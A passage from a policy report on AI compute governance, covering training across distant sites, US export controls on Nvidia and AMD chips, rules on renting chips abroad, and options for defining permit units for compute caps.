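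The copies of the model drift apart between exchanges. In tests over slow links, *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) found that exchanging every 1,000 steps instead of every 100 raised utilisation from 36% to 85% but worsened the model's perplexity from 18.7 to 28.2.

In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe training a 72-billion-weight model over the internet, which they call the largest run of this kind. Up to 20 participants at a time contributed at least eight B200s each. They alternated between computing for 20 minutes and exchanging changes to the model for about 70 seconds, so the chips were computing 94.5% of the time. This figure is a share of time, not of peak speed. For INTELLECT-1, an earlier model trained on up to 112 H100s, it was 82.1%.

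To achieve this, participants sent only 64 of every 4,096 values, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. That is 146 times less data than sending every value in 32 bits, but still about 2 GB from each participant. With 17 participants, each would download more than 30 GB per round, which takes over eight minutes at the stated limit of 500 megabits a second. The 70 seconds would fit a limit of 500 megabytes a second, so the run may have needed much faster connections than stated. At 500 megabits a second, the chips would have been computing only about 70% of the time.

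Lidin and colleagues compare the result with other models on MMLU, a test of knowledge with four options per question, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

| Model | Weights (billion) | Tokens (trillion) | Trained over | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 72 | 1.1 | Internet | 67.1% | 80.6% |
| Consilience | 40 | 1.2 | Internet | 24.2% | 63.7% |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 | 1 | Internet | 32.7% | 70.3% |
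| K2 | 65 | 1.4 | One cluster | 65.5% | 82.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 | 2 | One cluster | 65.6% | 84.3% |

Covenant-72B performs about as well as the two large models trained in one cluster, but one of them, Llama 2, dates from 2023, and the comparison is loose because the training data differed. Training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly 1/2,000 of the 10²⁷ that the largest runs are approaching. Consilience scored no better than guessing on MMLU.

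Smaller machines can also take part in training. *Agora* (2026) describes Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion weights that 330 contributors, mostly with consumer GPUs, trained on 500 billion tokens in 40 days. They split the model by layer, so no machine had to hold all of it. Epoch AI explains that splitting by layer works better for larger models because doubling a model's width doubles the traffic between layers but quadruples the arithmetic.

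#### Google's tests

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-weight model across four American regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, more than 20 times as fast as conventional methods would have. Each group of chips keeps training without waiting for the others. At every step it sends one of 24 fragments of the model to a central machine, and it receives the combined version about two steps later.

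The method also limits the damage from broken chips, which can stop the whole run in ordinary training. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) simulates 1.2 million chips that each fail about once a year. With eight separate groups, the cluster spends 88% of its time on useful work. Conventional training reaches 58% if it can continue with fewer chips and 27% if it can't, and Google's announcement uses the 27% figure for comparison.

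Google found little or no loss of quality in models of up to 9 billion weights. A 5-billion-weight model averaged 69.8% on text tests, compared with 70.1% with conventional training. Epoch AI is less optimistic, citing earlier research in which going from one site to eight was equivalent to cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. Extending that trend to 10,000 sites gives a factor of about six. The findings may be compatible, because closing a small gap in test scores can take a lot of extra training.

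### Better totals, weaker site limits

If distant chips can train a model almost as well as chips in one cluster, adding up their H100-equivalents becomes more accurate. Epoch AI's factor of 1.5 for eight sites would mean that 10,000 H100s spread across those sites do the work of about 6,700 in one place. Without methods for training across distant sites, slow links could make the chips almost useless for a large run.

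The same progress weakens limits on how many chips one site may hold. The MIRI draft would allow 16 unmonitored H100s per site, which would need four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP at half their peak speed. Twenty such sites working together could reach it in about 73 days. If training across sites reduces quality in line with Epoch AI's trend, they could match a conventional run of that size in a little over four months. Each participant in Covenant-72B had at least eight B200s, equivalent to 18 H100s, so the smallest participants were barely above the proposed limit.

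*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes companies that link several large data centres from communities that train over the internet. Large data centres are easy to find even when a run is spread across several. A community run is harder to police because participants can come and go without approval, as at least 70 did during Covenant-72B's training. Requiring a permit for every chip, wherever it is, would still cover community runs in principle, but only if the regulator could identify small owners and make them surrender permits.

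Epoch AI thinks such networks are unlikely to gather enough chips to match the largest developers this decade. It estimates that the networks' biggest runs have grown about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the largest runs overall, but they started about 1,000 times smaller. A site limit could therefore remain useful against the largest runs for some years but fail much sooner against runs near 10²⁴ FLOP.

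## What happened when chips were regulated by such units

No government has issued compute permits, but since October 2022 the United States has used numerical performance measures to decide which AI chips companies may export to China. Chipmakers redesigned their products in response, so these export controls are the nearest thing to a trial of a compute unit. BIS, the bureau that runs the controls, has changed what it measures several times, often after companies found a chip or a business arrangement that the existing measure did not cover.

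### Slower links: the A800 and H800

BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) dates the first rule to 7 October 2022. Under it, a chip needed a licence if it both scored at least 4,800 for speed multiplied by bit length, an early form of total processing performance (TPP), and had at least 600 GB/s of bandwidth to other chips, counting both directions. Nvidia's A100 needed a licence because it scored 4,992 and had exactly 600 GB/s of bandwidth, and the faster H100 needed one too.

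A chip was restricted only if it reached both limits, so Nvidia only had to reduce one. Within weeks it was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its links cut to 400 GB/s. In 2023 it added the H800, an H100 with its links cut from 900 GB/s to 400. Neither chip lost any speed in the number formats that AI developers mainly use, so an H800 still counts as one H100e.

The H800's slower links slowed some work. In the previous section's example, eight H100s that share each layer of a model spend 0.11 seconds on arithmetic and 0.02 seconds exchanging data for every 1,000 tokens. On H800s the exchange would take about 0.045 seconds, so the work would take about a fifth longer if the exchange didn't overlap with the arithmetic. Developers could reduce the delay by relying less on the links. Splitting individual layers between chips is the method that most needs fast links, and DeepSeek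 trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s without it. Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026), in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, consider it likely that DeepSeek trained its 2025 models partly on chips imported before BIS tightened the rules in 2023.

### Slower arithmetic: the H20

In October 2023 BIS dropped its link-speed test. Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) gives the main threshold as a TPP of 4,800, which the A800 and H800 both exceed. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more also needed a licence if its "performance density" was at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, counting only the parts made with advanced manufacturing processes.

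The density test discourages makers from dividing a fast chip into smaller ones. An A100 has an area of 826 square millimetres and so a density of about 6.0. If Nvidia had split the design into three chips, each would have had a TPP of only 1,664 but the same density, and would still have needed a licence. Four chips with a TPP of 1,248 each would not have needed a licence, but the buyer would have had to link four times as many chips.

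BIS also required exporters to notify it before shipping somewhat weaker chips to China, a category that Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) calls a "grey zone". It covered chips with either a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, has a TPP of 2,368, just over 1% below the first limit. It has the same area as the H100, 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 2.9, about 9% below the second limit. Two smaller Nvidia chips for China were also close to the limits. By the specifications usually quoted, the L20 has a density of about 3.1 and the L2 has a TPP of 1,544. It is very unlikely that all three were so close by chance. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* also describes the H20 as a direct response to the rule, with much less computing power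 and better memory.

The table compares the chips made for China with the ones they replaced. The figures for links are the ones usually quoted, which count both directions.

| Chip | TPP | Links (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Designed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 | General sale |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2.0 | 2022 rule |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 3.35 | General sale |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 3.35 | 2022 rule |
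| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 | 2023 rule |

Nvidia slowed the links between its chips when BIS measured them, but kept the chips' arithmetic speed. After BIS stopped measuring links, Nvidia restored them to full speed and reduced arithmetic speed instead. Neither rule limited memory bandwidth, and the H20 had more of it than the H100, so it can generate an answer for a single user faster. In December 2024 BIS restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory sold on its own, but not memory already packaged with a processor, so Nvidia could still ship the H20.

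### Limits on memory bandwidth

On 9 April 2025, BIS sent Nvidia a letter requiring a licence for the H20 and chips of equivalent performance. BIS was now regulating features that TPP leaves out. Nvidia told its investors that the requirement covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two.

This change had little time to affect chip design. In July, Nvidia announced that the White House had promised to grant licences for the H20. Rhodium Group notes that BIS had still not turned the letter into a published rule, and that officials were by then claiming they had always meant the restriction as leverage in trade talks with China. The same day, Nvidia announced another chip for China, the RTX Pro, but Rhodium Group thinks Nvidia would have sold it there anyway.

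The first published rule to limit both arithmetic and memory bandwidth came in January 2026, after President Trump had agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. Until then, BIS had presumed it would refuse such exports. According to the rule's text on GovInfo, BIS would now consider applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s.

The H200 is at about three-quarters of both limits. AMD's MI325X, the other chip that BIS gives as an example, is much closer, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s by its usual specifications. BIS seems to have set the limits to fit existing chips. Only chips already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule could qualify, so no maker could design a new chip to fit the limits, as Nvidia had done in 2023.

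BIS also stopped relying on manufacturers' specifications. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each batch and confirm its TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and interconnect bandwidth.

#### Half of American sales

The January rule also limits quantity. A maker's shipments of any product to China and Macau can't exceed half of what it has shipped of that product to American customers for use in the United States. Because each product has its own limit, BIS doesn't need a common unit to apply it.

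*Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimates that this would let China buy up to 850,000 H200s, assuming that 85% of the about 2 million Nvidia had sold went to American customers. Adding the MI325X brings the total to almost 900,000 H200-equivalents, about twice what CNAS expected Chinese factories to produce in 2026. The total would be 2.3 million if the government approved every chip that meets the limits.

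The ceiling can also rise as American customers buy more chips. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* (2026), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), projects that it will grow by about 150,000 chips a quarter at first, while CNAS expects little growth. Either way, the limit depends on past American purchases, not on how much computing power China ought to have.

Exporters have to bring the chips into the United States for testing before they go to China and pay a 25% tariff on them, which makes the policy slightly more like a permit scheme. But exporters can't trade the right to ship, and the tariff depends on a chip's price instead of its computing power. IAPS estimates that the tariff could raise at most $6.75 billion, or $7,500 on each of 900,000 H200s. Demand was uncertain. CNAS cites reports that Chinese customs officials were turning H200s away and that the government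 had told companies to buy them only when necessary.

### National quotas that nobody enforced

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, came closer to a compute cap because it limited whole countries by aggregate TPP. Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) describes its three groups of countries. The United States and 18 allies could receive unlimited chips, while BIS would normally refuse exports to China and other countries under American arms embargoes. Every other country had a default allocation of 790 million TPP. At 15,832 TPP per H100, that is

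790,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 49,900 H100s

A government that gave the United States satisfactory security commitments could increase its allocation by up to 100%, to nearly 100,000 H100s.

The rule didn't let importers trade shares of a national quota. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compared the rule to wartime rationing and predicted that companies in each country would race for the available chips. A company that arrived late couldn't buy an earlier one's share, even if it had a much better use for the chips. It could instead seek certification from BIS, which would give it access to more than six times the TPP otherwise available to its whole country.

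Small orders were another gap. The exemption mentioned earlier let each recipient import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), and the White House said at the time that such orders would not count towards the national caps. Thirty recipients that each imported the maximum could therefore have brought in more than a country's default allocation in one year.

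None of this affected real purchases. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026. The replacement rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), states that the earlier rule "has never been enforced". National Law Review reports that BIS removed the exception for small orders at the same time.

### The 12 million TPP trigger

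The 2023 rule restricted shipments of chips to China and to Chinese-owned companies elsewhere, but didn't clearly cover renting. Chinese companies began renting chips in Malaysia and other nearby countries. ChinaTalk estimates that by November 2026 chips rented abroad provided about a fifth of China's AI compute. They provided about a third of the compute that Chinese companies could use to train their most advanced models, equivalent to roughly 1.2 million H100s.

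BIS now argues that its 2023 rule already prohibited some of this renting, a claim that National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports with some disbelief. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that a company providing computing capacity was not exporting anything. Whichever reading is right, companies limited in the chips they could own had still been able to use chips that belonged to someone else.

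The interim final rule that BIS released on 16 November 2026, and which took effect three days later, deals with renting directly. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that gives companies from China and the other restricted countries access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. In H100s, that is

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758

The figure depends on rounding, since 758 chips just exceed the trigger at 15,832 TPP each but fall just below it at the rounded 15,824. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats an estimate of about 750 H100s or H200s.

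The table gives the smallest number of each chip that would exceed the trigger, and what that many chips could do. It uses the ratings from earlier sections and a memory bandwidth of 8 TB/s for the B200 and B300.

| Chip | Number needed | Total 16-bit speed (10¹⁸ FLOP/s) | Total memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2,404 | 0.75 | 4,800 |
| H100 | 758 | 0.75 | 2,540 |
| H200 | 758 | 0.75 | 3,640 |
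| B200 | 334 | 0.75 | 2,670 |
| B300 | 223 | 0.50 | 1,780 |

A customer who rents just under the limit gets more memory bandwidth from H200s than from H100s, as under a permit scheme. A customer who trains in 16 bits gets a third less arithmetic from B300s than from any other chip in the table. H20s don't seem to count, because the rule covers only chips in BIS's controlled categories and the H20 is below the 2023 thresholds. If so, a data centre could rent out thousands of them without reaching the trigger.

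The limit is low compared with the largest training runs. At 40% utilisation, 758 H100s would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. They could complete a run the size of DeepSeek-V3's, about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, in just over four months.

#### Adding up linked data centres

An operator can't avoid the trigger simply by dividing a customer's chips between buildings. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS adds up capacity across "linked data centers", meaning sites that operate as a unified whole by sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data. The links can be purely digital, so the sites may be in different countries.

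Suppose an operator rents a Chinese company 5 million TPP of computing power in Malaysia, 4 million in Indonesia and 6 million in Thailand. If the three sites work as one system, the total is 15 million and the rule applies. If they are separate, the rule doesn't apply, because each site is below the threshold.

It is less clear whether the limit applies to each customer separately or to all of them together. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes a limit on what a data centre provides to "a" restricted company, and advises operators to track compute for each customer group. Morrison Foerster refers to "companies" in the plural. An operator that rents 8 million TPP to each of two unrelated Chinese firms may be under the limit if they are counted separately and over it if they are counted together. Morrison Foerster suggests that industry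 comment on both the threshold and how customers' compute should be added up.

A customer could also rent 11 million TPP from each of ten unrelated operators, for a total equivalent to nearly 7,000 H100s. It could combine them using the methods for training across distant sites, with some loss of efficiency. The ten sites might then count as linked, but each operator might not know about the others. A permit regulator could deal with this better by recording all the permits each customer used, whichever operator supplied the chips.

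The rule also exempts chips used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose which videos a social media user sees. According to ChinaTalk, DayOne, which runs the two largest sites in the Malaysian state of Johor, gets 69% of its revenue from a company with a short-video platform, probably ByteDance. The same chips could train a language model, so someone has to check how they are used. A permit scheme that exempted some kinds of computing would need the same check.

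### How far the evidence carries over to permits

The H800 and H20 are good evidence that a chipmaker will reduce the specifications a regulator measures while preserving others. But both chips come from one company, and both were designed to meet pass-or-fail limits on individual chips. Raising the H20's TPP by 1.4%, to 2,400, would have put it in the grey zone. Under a permit scheme, the same change would only have meant surrendering 1.4% more permits, so designers would have no reason to keep a chip just below a particular TPP.

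Chipmakers would still gain from adding memory or faster links that needed no permits, and the gain would grow with the permit price. In the earlier example, a 2-dollar permit raised the H20's advantage over the H100 in memory bandwidth per dollar from 3.0 to 4.3 times. A 20-dollar permit would raise it to about 7 times. Permits might therefore have little effect on chip design while they are cheap, but could have a large effect if a tight cap made them expensive.

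Trade would weaken the pressure in one respect. Chinese companies accepted the H20's slow arithmetic partly because they couldn't legally buy anything better from Nvidia. In a permit market, a company that needed fast arithmetic could buy more permits and keep using ordinary chips. But the market for chips with low ratings could also be much larger, because a national or global cap would apply to every buyer, not only those in a few restricted countries. A chipmaker would then have more reason to pay for a new design instead of modifying an existing chip, as Nvidia did to make the H20.

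The quotas in aggregate TPP resemble a permit scheme more closely than the chip thresholds do, but they provide almost no evidence on this question. BIS never enforced the first, and the second was less than two weeks old at the start of December 2026. Neither let companies buy more capacity from one another. The growth of renting is better evidence, because it shows buyers adapting to a limit without any change in the chips. A permit scheme that covered only owners in one country would probably also lead companies to rent abroad.

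### Controlling the total instead of the chip

Phillips-Robins and Tan argue that American policy has focused too much on the quality of each chip. They define a country's total compute as its stock of AI chips weighted by each chip's effectiveness, and estimate that the United States has between 9 and 12 times as much as China. A limit on quality can't preserve that lead by itself, because a buyer can make up for weaker chips by buying more. They note that Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s.

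They accept that the Trump administration wants to sell chips to China and propose two limits. The United States would sell only chips no better than the best ones China can make in large numbers. The H200 would fail this test because, by their estimate, it has about 32% more processing power than Huawei's best chip and 50% more memory bandwidth. The government would also cap the number of chips sold so that the United States kept perhaps 8 or 9 times as much compute as China. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, wants to stop sales whenever the United States has less than 10 times China's compute.

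Small differences in the target ratio would have large effects on sales. If the United States had 10 million H100e and China had 1 million, a target ratio of 10 would allow no exports, a ratio of 9 would allow about 111,000 H100e, and a ratio of 8 about 250,000. If China instead bought the 900,000 H200s that the January rule may allow, the ratio would fall to 5.3. It could later rise again, since American compute has been growing about threefold a year, according to CNAS.

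The proposal improves on the chip thresholds because a chip designed to stay under a limit would still count towards the total. But the proposal also makes the choice of unit more important. Phillips-Robins and Tan don't specify how to weight a chip's effectiveness, and the choice of number format alone more than doubled the Institute for Progress's estimate of the American lead. If the two countries' stocks had different mixes of chips, a new weighting could change the ratio without anyone buying or selling a chip.

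Another difficulty, which Phillips-Robins and Tan acknowledge, is that nobody knows how much compute China has. The Trump administration estimated that Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000. If all the chips were as fast as Huawei's best, at roughly 0.76 H100e each, the estimates would differ by about 450,000 H100e, which is four times the exports allowed in the example at a ratio of 9. An error would also persist for years, because the chips would remain in use. A government that runs a permit scheme for its own companies could require them to register their chips, but to hold a ratio against a rival, it has to estimate the rival's stock.

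### Objections about enforcement

IAPS thinks the January rule's conditions are sensible but BIS can't enforce them. Exporters have to certify that sales to China won't delay American orders or divert factory capacity from American customers, but BIS can't see the factories' order books. CNAS doubts that any exporter can honestly certify this, because TSMC's chief executive has described demand for advanced production as about three times the supply.

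Once the chips are in China, BIS depends on the buyer to control who uses them. The H200 cannot be turned off remotely, and a threat to stop future sales does little to deter a company that has already bought hundreds of thousands of chips. CNAS adds that companies can use intermediaries to hide their involvement, as Huawei probably did when it obtained nearly 3 million chips from TSMC through another Chinese firm, Sophgo.

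These objections apply less strongly to a permit scheme for domestic data centres, because the regulator could inspect the sites and cut off a company that broke the rules. They would apply almost fully to an international scheme whose members refused inspections. Even a domestic regulator would need more staff and better systems than BIS, whose enforcement IAPS describes as running on "Google searches and Microsoft Excel".

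The November rule gives BIS somewhat better information. Exporters that ship advanced chips to American-owned companies in five countries with a high risk of smuggling must now report each product's TPP, quantity and destination every month. Those reports could become the start of a chip register. But ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department, which includes BIS, will enforce the rule firmly, and notes that the rule doesn't currently cover data centres inside the United States. In ChinaTalk's model, each additional tenth of China's rented compute that the rule stops would delay the growth of China's most useful compute by a little over a month by the end of 2028. Uncertainty about how much the rule will stop accounts for about half the spread in the model's results.

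## Units that count more than arithmetic

The A800 and H20 show that a chipmaker will cut what a regulator counts and keep or improve the rest. A unit for issuing permits would therefore have to reflect a chip's speed in each number format, its memory capacity and bandwidth, its links to other chips, and how long the owner holds or uses it. Time is easy to include because the regulator can multiply any rating by hours. The other specifications make the unit harder to trade, since each gives companies another figure to dispute. Buyers and sellers want one published number per chip that outsiders can check and owners can't manipulate.

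The H20 is a good test for any new unit because it has eight times as much memory bandwidth per H100e as the H100. The table gives the specifications of the H20 and B300 as multiples of the H100's.

| Chip | 8-bit speed | Memory bandwidth | Memory capacity | Links | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| H20 | 0.15 | 1.19 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.57 |
| B300 | 2.27 | 2.39 | 3.6 | 2 | 2 |

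The B300's row assumes 288 GB of memory and 1,400 watts, the figures usually quoted.

### A weighted sum of specifications

A regulator could keep a single permit but base it on several specifications. For example, a chip's rating might be

R = 0.5f + 0.3b + 0.1m + 0.1k

where f is its arithmetic speed, b its memory bandwidth, m its memory capacity and k the bandwidth of its links, all as multiples of the H100's. The weights here are only illustrative. They add up to 1, so the H100 still counts as one. The H20 comes to 0.65 and the B300 to 2.4. If the regulator also applied the earlier correction for 4-bit arithmetic to f, the B300 would rise to 2.9.

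At a rating of 0.65, the H20 has 1.8 times as much bandwidth per permit as the H100, down from eight times. A redesigned chip could have more, but the weights the regulator chooses limit how far designers can exploit each specification. Since R is always at least 0.3b, no chip can have more than 1/0.3, or 3.3, times the H100's bandwidth per permit, even if it has almost no arithmetic. The same reasoning limits arithmetic per permit to twice the H100's. Memory capacity has a weight of only 0.1, so a chip could have up to ten times as much of it per permit as the H100.

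This protection comes from adding the specifications instead of multiplying them. Suppose the rating were the square root of f × b. A chip with the H100's bandwidth and a hundredth of its arithmetic would count as 0.1, giving it ten times the H100's bandwidth per permit. Cutting the arithmetic further would raise bandwidth per permit without limit. A sum that gave f and b a weight of one half each would rate the same chip at 0.505, and its bandwidth per permit could never exceed twice the H100's.

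No set of weights suits every user. The formula above rates the H200 at 1.2. In the inference tests described earlier, an H200 did the work of 1.3 to 2.2 H100s, while in compute-bound training it should do little more than one. Giving memory more weight would make the rating more accurate for inference and less accurate for training. Each chipmaker would also lobby for low weights on its own chips' strengths, and no experiment could settle the argument, because the right weights depend on how people use the chips.

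A chip's data sheet also doesn't show what network its owner has connected it to. The k in the formula covers only the links built into a chip, so scattered chips would get the same total rating as they would in a single cluster.

### Separate caps on arithmetic and bandwidth

BIS limited both arithmetic and memory bandwidth in its January 2026 rule on chips for China, though only for individual chips. A permit scheme could cap the total of each. A company would then need arithmetic permits equal to the combined arithmetic speed of its chips, and bandwidth permits equal to their combined memory bandwidth, both measured relative to an H100. An H100 would need one permit of each kind. An H20 would need 0.15 arithmetic permits and 1.19 bandwidth permits, and a B300 would need 2.27 and 2.39.

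A company with 100,000 arithmetic permits could hold about 668,000 H20s under the H100e unit alone. If it also needed bandwidth permits and had 100,000 of them, it could hold only about 84,000 H20s. It would then have about 87,000 arithmetic permits left, which it could sell to a company that mainly trained models.

Trading the two permits would remove the need for the regulator to choose weights, because each permit's price would act as its weight and change with demand. If an arithmetic permit cost $1.50 and a bandwidth permit $0.50, an H100 would need $2 worth of permits and an H20 about $0.82. If companies began to generate far more text, bandwidth permits might rise to $1.50 and arithmetic permits fall to $0.50. The H100 would still need $2 worth of permits, but the H20 would now need $1.87.

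But memory bandwidth is hard to define for some new chips. The American company Cerebras makes a chip from an entire silicon wafer, the disc that factories normally cut into many chips. According to Techzine's *Cerebras partnership breathes new life into AWS Trainium*, the machine built around it can move 21 petabytes a second, as much as about 6,300 H100s. That figure is for memory on the chip, which holds only 44 GB. The machine would need thousands of bandwidth permits if on-chip memory counted, but might need none if it didn't, even though it would still generate text extremely fast.

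The start-up Taalas builds a model's weights into the chip's transistors, so they never move from memory. *Hardwired*, a newsletter article, describes Taalas's first chip, the HC1, which can run only Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Taalas claims the chip produces about 17,000 tokens a second for one user, 74 times as many as an H200, but nobody has published an independent test. That speed requires about 2.7 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, or 14% of the H100's 8-bit peak. The chip would therefore need few arithmetic permits and almost no bandwidth permits.

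Caps on arithmetic and bandwidth also leave out memory capacity. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) compares chips by their ratios of arithmetic to bandwidth and arithmetic to capacity. One example is the HTX301, an inference card that comes in two versions. The larger has twice as many chips as the smaller and the same ratio of arithmetic to bandwidth, so it would need twice as many permits of each kind, but it has four times the memory (512 GB instead of 128 GB). It would cost roughly 19,000 dollars to build. Because both versions use DDR5, the ordinary memory found in PCs and servers, their production wouldn't be limited by the shortage of high-bandwidth memory that would make it hard to assemble a huge fleet of H20s.

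A third permit for capacity would close that gap, but each new permit splits the market further. With a handful of large buyers, a market in bandwidth permits might have few trades, and one company could more easily corner it.

### An index of measured speed

Instead of adding up specifications, a regulator could time each chip on a set of standard tasks. If an H100 spends a share w of its time on each task and another chip does that task r times as fast, the other chip's rating is

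R = 1 / (w₁/r₁ + w₂/r₂ + …)

The part in brackets is how long the chip takes to finish what an H100 does in one hour.

In reinforcement learning experiments, Yan and colleagues compared the H20 with the H800, which matches the H100 in arithmetic and memory bandwidth. Their results, adjusted for the two chips' rental prices, imply that an H20 does rollout (generating attempts at problems) 0.95 times as fast as an H800, but weight updates only 0.11 times as fast. If an H100 would divide its time equally between the two tasks, an H20 needs about five hours to do one H100-hour of work, so its rating is 0.20. Based only on its specifications, the B300 would have a rating of about 2.3.

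The rating of 0.20 is fair for a company that uses its H20s for both tasks. But a company that used them only for rollout, and did its updates on other chips, would get 4.7 times as much rollout per permit as it would from H100s. A rating averaged over tasks therefore fails when companies divide the tasks between chips, which a permit market would encourage them to do.

Rating each chip by its best result on any task would prevent this, much as the TPP rule takes the highest result across formats. The H20 would count as 0.95, and no chip could beat the H100 per permit on any task in the set. But H20s would become very expensive to use for training, since each would need almost a whole permit to do a ninth of an H100's work. That would be unfair to some owners but wouldn't weaken the cap.

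#### How MLPerf works

MLPerf is the closest existing equivalent to such an index. MLCommons, a consortium of chipmakers, cloud companies and universities, writes the tests and publishes training and inference results separately, usually twice a year each. A training test measures how long a system takes to train a given model to a set level of quality. An inference test sends a trained model standard requests and measures how many it can answer, sometimes with a limit on response time.

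The companies that make or sell the hardware run the tests themselves. They submit their results with code and logs, and the other participants review them before publication. In the "closed" division, everyone must use an equivalent model, so the results reflect the hardware and its software. The "open" division allows changes to the model, such as removing some of its weights.

Companies choose which chips and tests to enter in MLPerf, and to win, their engineers can spend months tuning software for the few models tested. The rules forbid software that recognises the test and behaves differently, but a company can still work hardest on the models whose results everyone will see. An ordinary customer running a different model may get much less performance from the same chip.

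Permits would reverse chipmakers' incentive to score well, because a low score would make a chip cheaper to own. A maker could submit poorly tuned software, get a low rating and release better software a month later. The gain could be large, since six months of software work once made training on Nvidia's GB300 racks almost ten times as fast.

The regulator could accept results from anyone and use the highest. Rival chipmakers would then have a reason to find out how fast a competitor's chip could run, and the regulator could pay a reward for each new record. But ratings would rise after companies had bought the chips, and a company that had enough permits for all its chips in January might need more by June. Someone would also have to test the chips whose makers don't take part in MLPerf, and replace the tasks as models changed.

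### Separate permits for training and inference

Much of the difficulty so far comes from using one rating for both training and inference. The regulator could instead issue separate permits for the two, under separate caps, and rate each chip by its arithmetic speed for training and its memory bandwidth for inference. An hour on an H20 would then take 0.15 of a training permit or 1.19 inference permits, and an hour on a B300 would take 2.27 training permits or 2.39 inference permits.

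Inference also includes different kinds of work, such as reading prompts and generating answers. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, designed its Trainium chip for training but now plans to use it to read prompts while Cerebras machines generate the answers, according to Techzine. If the inference rating measured only bandwidth, companies could use few permits by reading prompts on chips with fast arithmetic but low bandwidth.

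Reinforcement learning is a more serious problem because it mixes training and inference in one job. Suppose a developer uses 10 million H100-hours on reinforcement learning, 80% of them for rollout. If permits cost $2 per H100-hour for training and 50 cents for inference, the developer pays $20 million if the whole job counts as training, but $8 million if rollout counts as inference. The developer would therefore want to classify rollout as inference, which is technically accurate.

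AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests avoiding this argument by setting a minimum share of compute that a company must spend on "external inference", meaning work for outside customers. As a stopgap, the government could set the share at 100%, which would stop companies from improving their models at all. With a minimum of 60%, a company with a million H100e could use at most 400,000 for training, rollout, experiments and its own staff combined. Rollout would fall under that limit because it isn't work for outside customers.

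A developer could try to get around the rule by selling compute to a friendly customer that ran rollouts on its behalf. The regulator would have to check who the large customers were and whether their outputs came back to the developer as training data. The minimum also doesn't limit the total, so it would need to be combined with a cap.

Another risk of making inference permits cheap or unlimited is that a company could make its existing models more capable by running them for longer, even if training were capped. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) questions whether large training runs are still the main chokepoint in AI progress. ChinaTalk argues that inference is becoming central to better capabilities, because a model that works longer on a problem can solve harder ones.

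#### Checking that inference isn't training

A company with inference permits might also train in secret. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, describes what a regulator would need to rule this out. Its author would be confident that the checks would slow training substantially only if at least one of three measures were in place.

One way to guard against hidden training is for the operator to prove that declared work accounts for more than 95% of its chips' computation, or to give a similar proof about their memory. Another is to wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, which would erase the changing weights that training has to keep. The last addresses the data that chips must exchange to train a model together, which an operator could disguise as ordinary answers. It is to recompute the chips' outputs on other machines so thoroughly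 that less than 0.01% of the capacity remains for hidden messages.

The author knows of no prototype that meets any of these standards. The standards are the author's estimates for current training methods, but they suggest that the checks would have to be much stricter than a label on a bill.

### Chips that can run models but not train them

In October 2026, a group of more than two dozen researchers proposed building the distinction into the chips. William Fithian, a statistician, and Wesley Holliday, a philosopher, both at the University of California, Berkeley, explained the plan in an interview with *Nautilus* magazine. They and the economist Barry Eichengreen also summarised it in *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, an article in the newspaper Mint.

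Under this "hardwired pause", the United States and China would agree to stop producing chips that can train leading models, for perhaps ten years. Factories would make inference-only chips instead, and the existing training chips would gradually go out of use. Until then, governments would have to register nearly all of them and verify that nobody was using them for training. An international body could keep some for open scientific work.

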